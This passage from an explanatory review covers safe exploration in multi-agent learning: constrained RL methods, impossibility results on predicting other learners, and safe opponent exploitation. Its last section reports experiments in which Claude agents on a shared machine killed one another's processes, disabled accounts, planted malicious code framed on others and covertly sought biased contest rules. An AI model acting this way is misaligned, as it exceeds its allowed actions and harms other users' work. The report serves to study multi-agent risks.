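The last term measures how much each policy changes in the state where it changes most. The factor ν is usually very large. If future costs lose 1% of their weight per step, ν is 39,600 times the largest difference that a single action can make to the expected cost. An agent that follows the theory can therefore change its policy only by tiny amounts.

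Gu and colleagues prove that no update lowers the reward or raises any expected cost above its limit, provided the starting joint policy is already safe.

The bound also has a gap, because it predicts an agent's cost from that agent's own actions. For example, a parked robot that cannot move can't affect whether another robot hits it, so the predicted change and ν are both zero, and the bound implies that its cost can't rise. But its cost does rise if another robot learns to take a short cut through the parking bay. Aydeniz and colleagues extend the bound to team costs, and their version has a similar gap. In Alatur and colleagues' two-agent game, switching to action 2 adds no cost if only one agent does it, so the bound doesn't account for the cost that arises when both switch.

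The version of MACPO that trains neural networks replaces the exact calculation with approximations:

- It limits the average change in a policy instead of the largest. If a policy changes by 5 in one state out of a thousand and not at all in the others, the largest change is 5 but the average is only 0.005.
- It treats reward and cost as though they changed in a straight line near the current policy.
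- It estimates both from a limited number of runs.
- If an update still breaks the limit, the agent takes a recovery step that only lowers the cost.

Gu and colleagues tested MACPO on simulated robots whose body parts were separate agents, starting from unsafe policies. Measured harm soon fell to almost zero. This is good evidence that the method can reduce harm, but the theorem does not cover runs that start from unsafe policies. A simpler variant, MAPPO-Lagrangian, uses an adjustable penalty like E2C's and generally earned more reward.

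Zheng and colleagues later tested finished policies on the load-pushing task. They trained each method six times and ran each resulting policy from the same 500 starting situations. The table gives the results with one obstacle.

| Method | Reached the goal | Never touched the obstacle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (no limit) | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
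| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

The team trained with MACPO touched the obstacle about as often as the team with no limit, and never reached the goal. This is consistent with MACPO's theorem, because a policy can meet a limit on average cost and still make light contact in most runs. SafeDiSTL did far better, but it penalized the worst violation while the other methods added up the cost of every step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the blame. With three obstacles, even SafeDiSTL reached the goal without contact in only 3.5% of runs.

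### A fixed controller beneath a learned planner

In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a fixed controller, rather than learning, to keep robots safe. A neural network learns only where each robot should go next, picking a new nearby target every eight steps. The controller then steers the robot towards the target and overrides any unsafe movement.

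Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from its neighbour. At a distance of 3 metres, it has 2 metres of *slack*. The controller treats the slack μ as an extra variable and makes sure that

distance − 1 − μ = 0

always holds. The combinations of positions and slack that satisfy this equation form a surface, the *constraint manifold*, and the controller permits only movements along it. The robot can therefore approach its neighbour only as fast as the slack shrinks, and the slack shrinks more and more slowly as it nears zero.

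Filters based on barrier functions follow similar logic but usually have to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Guo and colleagues' controller uses a direct formula instead, which cut the estimated training time from 137 hours to about 9.

If every robot starts safe and uses this controller, the whole team provably stays safe at every moment, whatever targets the planner picks. Unlike a limit on average cost, this guarantee would cover the first day of training. But the robots must have an accurate model of how they move, and there must always be an action that satisfies the condition. Each robot must also know its neighbours' positions and velocities, and may also need to know their current accelerations. The required distance between two robots grows with the speed at which they approach each other, so a robot needs its neighbour's acceleration to calculate how fast that distance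 is changing.

The required distance also depends on both robots being able to brake. If they approach each other at 2 metres per second and each can slow down by 1 metre per second every second, they need 1 metre to stop. If only one brakes, they need 2 metres.

Guo and colleagues tracked the share of agents that stayed safe for a whole run while the planner was learning. In all six simulated environments, this share stayed close to 100% throughout training. Methods that had to learn safety, including MAPPO-Lagrangian, were unsafe early on. The paper puts the remaining violations at under 2% and gives four causes:

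- The simulator moves in discrete steps, while the proof assumes continuous time.
- Each robot considers only a fixed number of its nearest neighbours and obstacles, and a new one can enter this group suddenly.
- Robots have imperfect information about their neighbours.
- A robot on flat ground can steer in only two independent directions, so it can't fully respond to more than two urgent limits at once.

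Another test measured the contributions of the controller and the planner separately. Each cell gives the share of agents that stayed safe, then the share that both stayed safe and reached their goals.

| Environment | Heads straight for the goal | With the safety controller | With the controller and learned planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading out over several goals | 32.2% / 32.2% | 97.6% / 49.2% | 99.8% / 87.3% |
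| Vehicles that steer like bicycles | 61.0% / 59.2% | 97.2% / 54.7% | 98.6% / 64.7% |
| Drones with simple dynamics | 74.4% / 40.0% | 99.6% / 42.9% | 99.8% / 93.7% |

The controller provides most of the safety, and the planner provides most of the success. The planner also affects safety, although it makes no difference in the theorem. In the first environment, the planner cut violations from 2.4% to 0.2%, probably because it led the robots into fewer crowded situations.

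These percentages refer to single agents, so the chance that a whole team gets through a run without any violation is lower.

The controller never changes, so a target has the same effect throughout training, which removes one source of non-stationarity. Guo and colleagues conclude that the planners face a stationary problem, which is true of the team as a whole but not of each robot, because its teammates' planners are still learning. The method is also unsuited to tasks that require contact with objects, such as the load-pushing task.

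### An exploration budget that protects the reward

In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) describe their method as "conservative". Like E2C, it rewards agents for new experiences. The bonus is large if the agent's current state would take a long time to reach from any state it has already visited in the episode. They worry that a team will pursue novelty so much that it forgets how to do its task.

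Each agent has an exploration budget z, which works as a target for novelty instead of a ceiling. The algorithm compares two numbers:

- the team's improvement in task reward over a reference policy, such as the previous one
- the agent's novelty minus z.

The agent then works on whichever is smaller, the surplus of its novelty over its budget or the improvement in the team's reward. Suppose an agent has a novelty of 10 and a budget of 7, so its surplus is 3. If the team's reward has improved by 5, the agent works on novelty. If the reward has improved by only 2, or has fallen, the agent works on the task. This way of rewriting a problem with an extra variable is called the *epigraph form*, and it avoids choosing how much novelty is worth in units of reward.

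To raise the budgets, the algorithm picks the run with the most novelty among recent runs whose task reward was above a running average. It then moves each agent's budget part of the way towards the novelty that the agent reached in that run. With a step of 10%, a budget of 7 and a novelty of 12, the new budget is 7.5. If no recent run had a reward above the average, the budgets stay the same.

Son and colleagues' method earned more reward than the competing methods in their tests. When they tried an adjustable penalty instead, coordination collapsed unless the penalty started high enough.

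"Conservative" here means only that exploration should not reduce the team's reward. The algorithm does not limit collisions or other hazards, and a run that damages a robot counts as a success if its reward is high enough. A designer could include a penalty for damage in the reward, but the method would then protect the combined score and could still trade safety for speed. Son and colleagues leave safety constraints for future work.

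### What simulated accidents can show

Most of these experiments measure safety by an average, which can hide the worst accidents. In E2C, an unsafe event counts as 1 whether two rovers brush against each other or destroy each other. SafeDiSTL measures how bad the worst violation in a run was, but its limit applies to an average over many runs.

Rare accidents are also hard to detect. Zheng and colleagues tested each method in 3,000 runs, a fairly large number for this field. But a policy that caused a disaster in one of every 1,000 runs on average would still have a 5% chance of causing none in 3,000.

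Harm during training is even harder to judge from these results, because simulated robots carry on undamaged after every crash. A limit of 20 collisions per episode allows 20,000 collisions in 1,000 practice episodes. A team's final collision rate does not show how much harm came before it. Suppose two teams average 60 collisions per episode until they drop to 20. If the first takes 500 episodes to drop and the second takes 5,000, the first has 20,000 collisions above the limit and the second has 200,000.

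Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, counted collisions separately during and after training. Their three simulated agents used a filter that predicts how changing the agents' actions will affect the distances between them. Under normal conditions, the agents had no collisions in either phase, over ten training runs of 8,000 episodes each. But before the count began, the agents moved at random to collect the data that the filter learned from. Real robots would need to get such data from old records, an accurate simulator or actual collisions.

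## Two players who each try to learn the other's behaviour

Most of the agents described so far had help in predicting one another, such as a shared map, a fixed turn order or a promise that a shield enforces. Economists have studied a model without any such help, in which two players repeatedly play the same small game. Each player sees the other's past moves but not how the other decides. The players have no terrain to explore, so they are uncertain only about each other.

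A standard example is *matching pennies*. In each round, players A and B turn their coins to heads or tails at the same moment. If the coins match, B pays A 1, and if they differ, A pays B 1. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. In its only Nash equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability and earn nothing on average. Predicting the other player here means getting the probabilities right, so if B chooses this way, A predicts B perfectly by giving heads a probability of 50%.

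### When learning succeeds

A strategy for the repeated game gives a move, or probabilities for each move, after every possible history, so it includes the player's way of learning. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) let each player start with beliefs about which strategy the other is using. The players update these beliefs by Bayes' rule, know their own payoffs and choose whatever they expect to earn them the most. If each player's beliefs are compatible with what the other does, both eventually predict the future of the game accurately, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

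The players' beliefs are compatible if each player gives the other's true strategy some positive probability, however small. Economists call this a "grain of truth". Suppose A is 99% sure that B chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and 1% sure that B always plays heads. If B does always play heads, A's belief in this rises to 91% after ten rounds.

If A's beliefs contain a grain of truth, so that A gives the true strategy some weight w, then by a standard bound the squared errors in A's predicted probabilities add up to at most ½ ln(1/w) on average, however long the game lasts. There is no bound if w is zero. If w is 1%, the total is at most 2.3, so A's prediction is off by more than 0.1 in at most 230 rounds on average.

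Even when the theorem applies, the players learn only about situations that arise. A robot that always gives way at the bridge may predict perfectly that its neighbour will drive on and never find out what the neighbour would do if the robot didn't give way, so its beliefs about that case can stay wrong forever.

### Beliefs that leave out what happens

No beliefs are broad enough to cover every strategy, so the condition cannot be satisfied that way, as Nachbar (1997) explains in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*. For any method of prediction, there is a strategy that always makes the move with the lower predicted probability, so that probability is always wrong by at least ½. B would like to play this way in matching pennies, because if A expects heads, A plays heads, and B wins with tails.

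Beliefs therefore have to leave out some strategies, and they tend to leave out those a well-informed opponent would use. In Nachbar's example, each player thinks the other will either toss a coin, always play heads or always play tails. Each player's best plan under these beliefs is to watch the first round and then commit to heads or tails. If B opens with heads, A rules out "always tails" and plays heads from then on. B does the reverse, playing tails from then on if A opens with heads.

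| First round | A's later moves | B's later moves | Winner of every later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play heads | heads | tails | B |
| A heads, B tails | tails | tails | A |
| A tails, B heads | heads | heads | A |
| Both play tails | tails | heads | B |

In the first row, A has seen B play heads once and then only tails. This rules out both constant strategies, so A concludes that B is flipping a coin. After twenty losses in a row, that explanation requires one-in-a-million bad luck, but A has no other. Heads and tails do equally well against a coin, so A also has no reason to change.

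Adding more strategies to the beliefs doesn't solve this. Nachbar considers any set of strategies that is *neutral*, which roughly means that it treats both players and all actions alike, does not depend on the payoffs, and includes trivial variations of its own members. The set must also contain a deterministic version of any random strategy in it and must not shrink when a player gets more actions. The strategies a computer program can carry out form such a set.

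Suppose a deterministic strategy s from the set is A's best choice. By neutrality, B's set contains a strategy that beats s in every round. If A could learn to predict that strategy, A would do better by reacting to it than by playing s. So either A can't learn to predict everything in B's set, or A's best strategy lies outside the set that B can learn to predict. The theorem covers repeated games in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, provided the players care little enough about the future. In matching pennies and several other games, it holds however much they care about the future.

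Nachbar claims only that caution in forming beliefs can't rule out a failure to learn, not that failure is certain or even likely. If both players start out certain that the other tosses a coin, their predictions are right from the first round, but only because they began in equilibrium, not because they learned to reach it. A later paper, *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003), generalises the impossibility theorem.

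Players with the same goal can also fail in this way. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor every day and pass safely only if both keep left or both keep right. They hold the same three beliefs as before, and on the first day A keeps left while B keeps right. A then switches permanently to the right and B to the left. They collide every day, and each believes that the other is choosing at random. People would probably stop colliding by talking to each other, which the model does not allow.

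*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) points out that players need to be able to learn only the strategies that are optimal to play, not every strategy in the set. It proves that this weaker requirement can be met in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games like this one. The robots can therefore have beliefs that lead them to pass safely, but somebody has to give them those beliefs.

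### Players who do not know each other's payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, obtain a stronger result by making each player uncertain about what the other wants. Their players compete for prizes such as ice cream and milkshakes instead of money, and neither knows exactly how much the other likes each prize.

A perfectly rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected payoff. Suppose A earns 1 for matching on heads and 1.02 for matching on tails, and loses 1 for a mismatch. A is then indifferent only if it predicts that B will play heads with probability 101/201, or about 50.25%. A will always play heads if it predicts 50.3%, and always tails if it predicts 50.2%. A's predictions depend on past moves, so A can hold only finitely many different predictions after any given number of rounds.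 If the payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that one of these predictions makes A exactly indifferent is zero.

At least one player must therefore be choosing one action with certainty. If the other player predicts this, it also has a single best reply. But in matching pennies, no two actions are best replies to each other, so at least one of the players has made a bad prediction.

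This argument covers players who think only about the current round. Foster and Young extend it to players who also care about future payoffs, as long as they value them less than present ones. Their theorem concerns two-player games that are nearly zero-sum and whose equilibria all give every action some chance of being played. The players must be perfectly rational and learn only from observed actions, but they can have any beliefs and use any learning method. If the uncertainty about payoffs is small enough, with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to equilibrium.

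The theorem depends heavily on perfect rationality. Its argument does not apply to a player that randomises between two almost equally good actions. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, by the same two researchers, studies players who are rational only up to a small error. Each player holds a hypothesis about the other, tests it often against recent moves, and replaces it when it fails. As Hart and Mas-Colell later summarised the result, such players are close to equilibrium most of the time but keep leaving it.

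Foster and Young also acknowledge that the players' average behaviour may look like an equilibrium to an outsider. This happens in *fictitious play*, in which each player assumes that the other's past frequencies will continue and picks the best reply. In matching pennies, each player's frequencies of heads and tails approach 50%, although neither player ever chooses at random.

An average of this kind can be badly misleading about safety. Suppose two robots have to leave a room by different doors and collide if they pick the same one. Each starts with a tally of 1 for the other robot choosing the left door and 1.5 for the right. Both expect the other to go right, so both go left and collide. The tallies are now 2 and 1.5, so both go right and collide again. They keep switching doors together and colliding forever. Each robot's tallies correctly show that the other uses each door half the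 time, so it estimates the risk of a collision at about 50%, but the actual rate is 100%.

### Learning rules that ignore the other's payoffs

The theorems so far assume that players are rational. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, drop that assumption and consider only what information a learning rule uses. A rule is *uncoupled* if a player's adjustments depend on its own payoffs and on everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoffs. Nearly all the learning agents in the previous sections use uncoupled rules, unless they share a reward. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no uncoupled rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games that have exactly one Nash equilibrium.

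The example with a finite number of actions has three players in a circle, each of whom wants to choose differently from the next. In equilibrium, each player picks each of the two actions with probability 50%. If player 3's reward for one of the two possible mismatches were 1.1 instead of 1, player 1 would pick one action with probability 52.4% in equilibrium, and the other players would stay at 50%.

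Suppose player 1 is at 52.4% and the others are at 50%. In the game with the reward of 1.1, this is the equilibrium, so player 1 must stay there. Player 1 doesn't know player 3's reward, so it must also stay at 52.4% in the original game, where that is not the equilibrium. The same argument applies to the other two players, so no player corrects its own deviation. Any correction has to come from the players' reactions to one another, and Hart and Mas-Colell show that those reactions always push the group away from equilibrium in at least one direction.

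The theorem covers rules that change strategies smoothly and without randomness, based only on the current situation. It still allows some uncoupled rules to converge in all two-player zero-sum games, including matching pennies, and others to converge in two-player potential games, which include games where two teammates share a reward. In both classes, a player that knows its own payoffs also knows a lot about the other's.

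Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria, in which a signal coordinates the players. Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that there must be some coordination either in the equilibrium or in how the players reach it. Their later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, shows that random moves and some memory also help. If the game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises, players who remember the last two rounds can almost surely find one. However, they find it by searching through combinations of actions, and in the climbing game that search may include a payoff of −30.

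### How drift limits prediction

None of these theorems shows how large the errors are in practice, but a simple calculation gives a rough idea without any assumption about rationality. Suppose B's probability of playing heads changes by at most v per step, and A estimates it from the share of heads in the last n steps.

A's estimate has two sources of error. One is chance, which shrinks as a/√n. For a probability near 50%, setting a to 1 covers the error about 95% of the time. The other is age. An observation from i steps ago reflects a probability that may have changed by as much as v × i since then, and over the whole window the average change is about vn/2. The total error is therefore about

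a/√n + vn/2.

A longer window reduces the first part and increases the second. With a = 1 and v = 0.001, the result is as follows.

| Window (steps) | Error from chance | Error from age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window,

n = (a/v)^(2/3),

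which is 100 steps here. The error at that point is 1.5 × a^(2/3) × v^(1/3), or 0.15. A can watch for a million steps and still do no better, because only the last hundred or so are informative. A could extrapolate if B's probability moved steadily in one direction, but this would make matters worse whenever B turned back.

In matching pennies, an error of 0.15 means that A can't tell which way B leans unless B plays heads less than 35% or more than 65% of the time. With hazards, the error can be larger than the risk itself. If B drives onto the bridge without warning in 2% of steps, *a* falls to about 0.28 because rare events are less noisy, but the best achievable error is still about 0.06, three times the risk A is trying to measure.

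Because the formula contains a cube root, halving the error requires B to change eight times more slowly. To bring the error down to 0.01 with a = 1, v has to be about 3 in 10 million, and at that rate B would need more than three million steps to go from never playing heads to always playing it. If B's policy stays fixed while A measures it, as it does when agents take turns, the second part of the error disappears, and A reaches an error of 0.01 after 10,000 steps.

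A designer who controls both agents can set v by limiting how far each policy may move per update. A tighter limit makes the agents easier to predict but slows their learning. If A does not control B, A has to guess v, and a sudden change in B's policy violates the assumption.

### Probing a player who is learning

A could try to learn faster by experimenting, but B sees the experiments and learns from them too. If A plays heads ten times to find out how B responds to a run of heads, B concludes that A favours heads and moves towards tails. A has measured how B treats a player who favours heads, which is not how B would have treated A without the experiment. Foster and Young identify this feedback as the root of their impossibility result, because a player has to act in order to predict the next move, and the action may change what the player was trying to predict.

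Robots have the same problem. If robot A edges onto the bridge to see whether robot B will stop, and B stops, A learns that B gives way to robots that drive aggressively, and B learns that A drives aggressively. Both lessons may be out of date as soon as A returns to driving normally.

A player who knows the other's learning rule can exploit it. A common rule is Hedge, under which the probability of an action grows exponentially with what it would have earned in the past. *The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (2023) studies how best to play against it. In matching pennies, A can profit simply by alternating between heads and tails. Suppose B runs Hedge with a constant learning rate of 0.1. After A plays heads, B plays tails with a probability of 55%, so A wins 0.10 on average by playing tails next. The totals for B's two actions are then equal again, and B returns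 to 50%. A earns nothing on average from the rounds in which it plays heads, so its overall gain is about 0.05 per round for as long as B keeps learning at this rate. Hedge can't respond to this obvious pattern because it uses only the total each action would have earned.

When B's learning rate is 1, A's average gain rises to 0.38. Reacting quickly therefore makes B easier to manipulate, but if B reacted slowly, it would adapt too late when A really did change. Damer, Gini and Rosenschein study this kind of influence in a simplified game with alternating moves. They use simulated annealing, a randomised search method, to find the best strategies against opponents that learn.

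### Using a model without relying on it

A player who can't be sure of its model may still be able to use it safely. In matching pennies, A can toss a coin and expect to earn zero whatever B does. Zero is the *value* of the game, the most that A can guarantee. The question is whether A can try to earn more by acting on what it has learned, without losing this guarantee.

In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling define an ε-safe strategy as one that can lose at most ε compared with a safe value. If A plays heads with probability p, it does worst when B always plays tails, earning an average of 1 − 2p. With ε at 0.2, A may therefore play heads up to 60% of the time. If B plays heads 80% of the time, A earns 0.12 per round by playing heads 60% of the time. Always playing heads would earn A 0.60 per round but could lose 1.

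According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), McCracken and Bowling conjectured that no method could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that this is sometimes possible. Its algorithms rely on *gifts*, which are mistakes by the opponent that raise a player's expected earnings above the value of the game while that player still plays safely.

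In ordinary matching pennies, if A chooses by flipping a fair coin, A's expected payoff is zero whether B plays heads or tails. B therefore can't make a mistake that benefits A (a "gift") until A takes a risk. The following version gives B a third action, to pass. The numbers are A's payoffs.

| | B plays heads | B plays tails | B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays heads** | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **A plays tails** | −1 | 1 | 1 |

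The value is still zero, because B has no reason to pass. But suppose B passes once while A is tossing its coin. A then has a surplus of 1 over the value, which it can risk. If A's model predicts that B will play heads, A can play heads for certain. If B plays tails, A loses the surplus and goes back to tossing the coin. If B plays heads, the surplus grows to 2. As long as A never risks more than its surplus, its expected total can't fall below zero.

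A may save for later risks only what its strategy earned on average against B's actual move, not what it won by luck. Suppose A chooses its move by tossing a coin in the ordinary game and, if it wins 1, risks that 1 in the next round. In the worst case, A ends with 0 after a lucky first round and −1 after an unlucky one. Its average is then −½, so A has lost the guarantee by treating luck as a gift.

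Other methods put limits on the model itself:

- *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes an algorithm that keeps a set of strategies likely to contain the opponent's true one, and earns more than the guaranteed payoff with high probability. Its tests included rock-paper-scissors and a robot that prepared to return serves at table tennis.
- The *restricted Nash response*, which *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends to several players and games that are not zero-sum, assumes that the opponent follows the model with some probability and otherwise plays its best reply. In matching pennies, if the model says that B always plays heads, A should go on tossing a coin until it trusts the model more than half, and then always play heads.
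- *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses restricted responses in games small enough to solve. Before using one, it calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and it sets how much of this risk to accept between repeated hands.
- *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) combines a safe strategy with a learning algorithm and proves that a player can exploit weak opponents in repeated zero-sum games "with essentially no expected risk".

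Under the first approach, if A estimates that B plays heads 80% of the time, give or take 15 points, heads is the better choice across the whole range and earns at least 0.30 on average. If the estimate is 60%, the true figure could be 45%, so A should choose by tossing a coin. Drift in B's behaviour therefore reduces what A can safely gain, but A can keep its guarantee if it knows the limit on the drift.

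### When no action is safe against every partner

Safe exploitation works because A can fall back on tossing a coin, which protects A against every possible B, including one that knows A's strategy. Robots at the bridge can similarly fall back on waiting, because a robot that waits can't overload the bridge.

In the room with two doors, there may be no such fallback. If both robots have to leave at once, each is safe only if its partner takes the other door. By choosing a door at random, a robot can guarantee that it avoids a collision half the time, whatever its partner does. This guarantees a minimum payoff in the mathematical sense, but it is useless as a safety guarantee because the robot still crashes in half of its attempts. The warehouse robots that had no worst-case shield were in a similar position until they could rely on one another's promises.

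The idea of savings doesn't apply to physical safety either. A player that has earned 1 more than the game's value can lose that 1 and be no worse off than before it earned it, but a robot's hundred safe trips through a door don't make a later collision acceptable.

Player A must also know the payoffs to work out what outcome it can guarantee itself. If it is still learning which actions do damage, it can't calculate its worst-case loss, so it needs pessimistic estimates of the hazards before it can protect itself against the other player.

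### Independent learning in a changing world

Matching pennies has no state that changes with the players' actions. In a Markov game, each player's action also affects the states in which all the players act later, which makes learning from one's own experience much harder.

Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, study players who see only the effects on themselves and share neither messages nor random numbers. The aim is to reach a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a distribution over joint policies in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a different policy. This requirement is much weaker than a Nash equilibrium. When players repeat a one-shot game, ordinary independent learning approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium on average.

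Yorulmaz and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always find a precise equilibrium of a Markov game in polynomial time when players learn independently. Their proof relies on "ETH for PPAD", the unproven assumption that PPAD, a class of problems related to finding equilibria, takes close to exponential time to solve. Earlier hardness results that they cite do not use this assumption. One of them shows that independent learning with vanishing regret is as hard as any problem in PPAD, even in games with a fixed number of steps.

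They also give an algorithm that does work, slowly. In games of H steps, its error after T episodes shrinks in proportion to

T^(−3/(3H+1)),

if each player learns exactly how good each of its actions would have been. To cut the error to a tenth, the players need about 22 times as many episodes if H is 1, about 2,150 times as many if H is 3, and about 22 billion times as many if H is 10. The algorithm is still an advance, because earlier methods for such games needed the players to share random numbers or other information. Two-player zero-sum games are easier, and several independent methods with guarantees exist for them.

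A coarse correlated equilibrium concerns only what players would gain by deviating. It doesn't limit the damage they do while learning, or afterwards if their objectives don't account for it.

The players may also have no exact equilibrium to learn. A *stationary* policy depends only on the current state, and *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) deals with games that have no Nash equilibrium in such policies. One of its test cases is Hide-or-run. In the usual version, one player hides and wants to run home, while the other has a single snowball. The first player is hit only if the second throws at the moment the first runs, and can run home safely once the snowball has missed.

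If the runner runs with a probability of 1% in each round, the thrower's best chance of a hit is 1%. Lowering the probability of running to 0.1% reduces that chance to 0.1%, but the runner may then have to wait a thousand rounds on average instead of a hundred. The runner can always do slightly better by lowering the probability further, but not to zero, because the runner has to run to get home. The runner therefore has no best policy, and the game has no exact equilibrium, although some policies come arbitrarily close.

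He and Parker's algorithm learns how the players' actions change the state and keeps error bars on every probability. It returns either an approximate equilibrium or a certificate that no exact one exists. With high probability, any certificate it returns is correct, but it may return an approximate equilibrium even when no exact one exists. The number of runs it needs grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, and with the fourth power of the length of a run, so doubling the length multiplies the number of runs by 16.

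Mavroforas and Roosta (2026), in *Equilibrium Learning in Unbounded Stochastic Games with Gaussian Transitions*, use Gaussian processes to learn unknown dynamics from a single run that never restarts. After each step, their algorithm updates the model, solves a simplified version of the game and gives each agent its part of the solution. They prove that this leads to an approximate Nash equilibrium if the model becomes accurate and small changes in it don't make the algorithm jump from one equilibrium to another. The second condition could fail in the corridor, where keeping left and keeping right are equally good, so tiny changes in the estimated friction of the floor could make the algorithm switch sides after every update.

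Both methods use a central learner that computes the policies of all the players. Neither player has to guess what the other believes, so there is no conflict between predicting and choosing well, and the only uncertainty left is about the environment. He and Parker's learner steers both players towards combinations of actions that it has rarely tried. This makes learning efficient, but it would be dangerous if one of those combinations put two robots on the bridge.

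## Language-model agents that share a workspace

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, decides what to do next. It can run commands, edit files and write to other agents, so it has far more choice than the players in matching pennies, who have two moves and know what each one does. Exploration here means trying actions without yet knowing how they will affect shared files, a market or other agents. For example, an agent that restarts a server to see whether that fixes a fault may also destroy an hour of another agent's work.

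These agents can learn within a conversation or through training. Within a conversation, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed, but the agent's behaviour changes as commands return results and messages arrive. Its policy stays the same, because a policy specifies what to do after every possible history, but to another agent that can't see the history, this looks just like a change of policy. Training the weights on the results does change the policy.

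Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments of the first kind with groups of Claude agents. The agents' failures fit the categories that Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) base on agents' goals in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and *conflict* is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. *Collusion* is cooperation that nobody else wants, for example among sellers who should be competing.

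### Three agents and one program

In the conflict experiment, three copies of the same model worked on a shared machine, each with instructions to rewrite a Python program in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 runs for each model, each lasting up to four hours.

At first, each agent could see only that its work kept disappearing. Another agent might have been sabotaging it, or might simply have had different instructions. All the models quickly assumed sabotage. They wrote scripts that killed one another's processes in a loop, disabled one another's accounts and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's. Each counterattack looked to its victim like further evidence of sabotage. Hammond and colleagues include such feedback loops among the *destabilising dynamics* that can arise when systems adapt to one another. They also list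 cycles, as when the two robots kept switching doors together, and sudden transitions in a group's behaviour.

Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions, apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead agreed to a contest between the programming languages, and the losing agents gave up what their users had asked for. In one of these, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust.

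The 98% figure describes how the runs ended, but safe exploration also concerns the harm done during them. Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, so serious damage could come first.

Unlike the robots in earlier sections, which could not attack one another's safeguards, a language-model agent with administrator rights can disable any safeguard that runs on the shared machine. A shield for such agents therefore has to run somewhere they can't reach.

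### When every agent has the same idea

In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They flooded it with programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. As on the bridge, a tactic that works for one agent fails when all of them use it. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules, but expects the forum's success to depend on the agents' instructions and on how cooperative the model is.

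Copies of one model are especially prone to this because they tend to make the same choice. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch (a separate line of work on the shared code).

The risk calculations in the first section assumed that agents explore independently. Suppose ten agents each have a 5% chance of trying a dangerous command. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tries it is 40%, and the chance that all ten do is about one in ten trillion. If they always make the same choice, both chances are 5%. Accidents are rarer in the second case, but each one involves the whole group, so the other nine agents can't serve as a backup. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and come from different developers.

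The game experiment ran for 12 hours with 10 to 80 agents that shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic measured the fraction of proposed changes that the agents merged into the main version. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, this fraction fell steeply as the group grew, because changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes but hardly worked on one another's files, which left less chance of conflict. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its work. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

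Sharing worked better when no agent depended on another's work. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, each on its own virtual machine, with a forum for exchanging findings. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (units of text), while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. The comparison overstates the group's advantage, because about half of the flaws it found were in parts of the code that the separate agents had no instructions to search. In the parts that both searched, the group and the separate agents used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

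Agents can share discoveries through a forum, as the drones do through their map, but the discoveries can be dangerous. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* analyses a real incident in which agents carried out an attack using exploits that other agents had posted on a message board.

### Sellers who match prices

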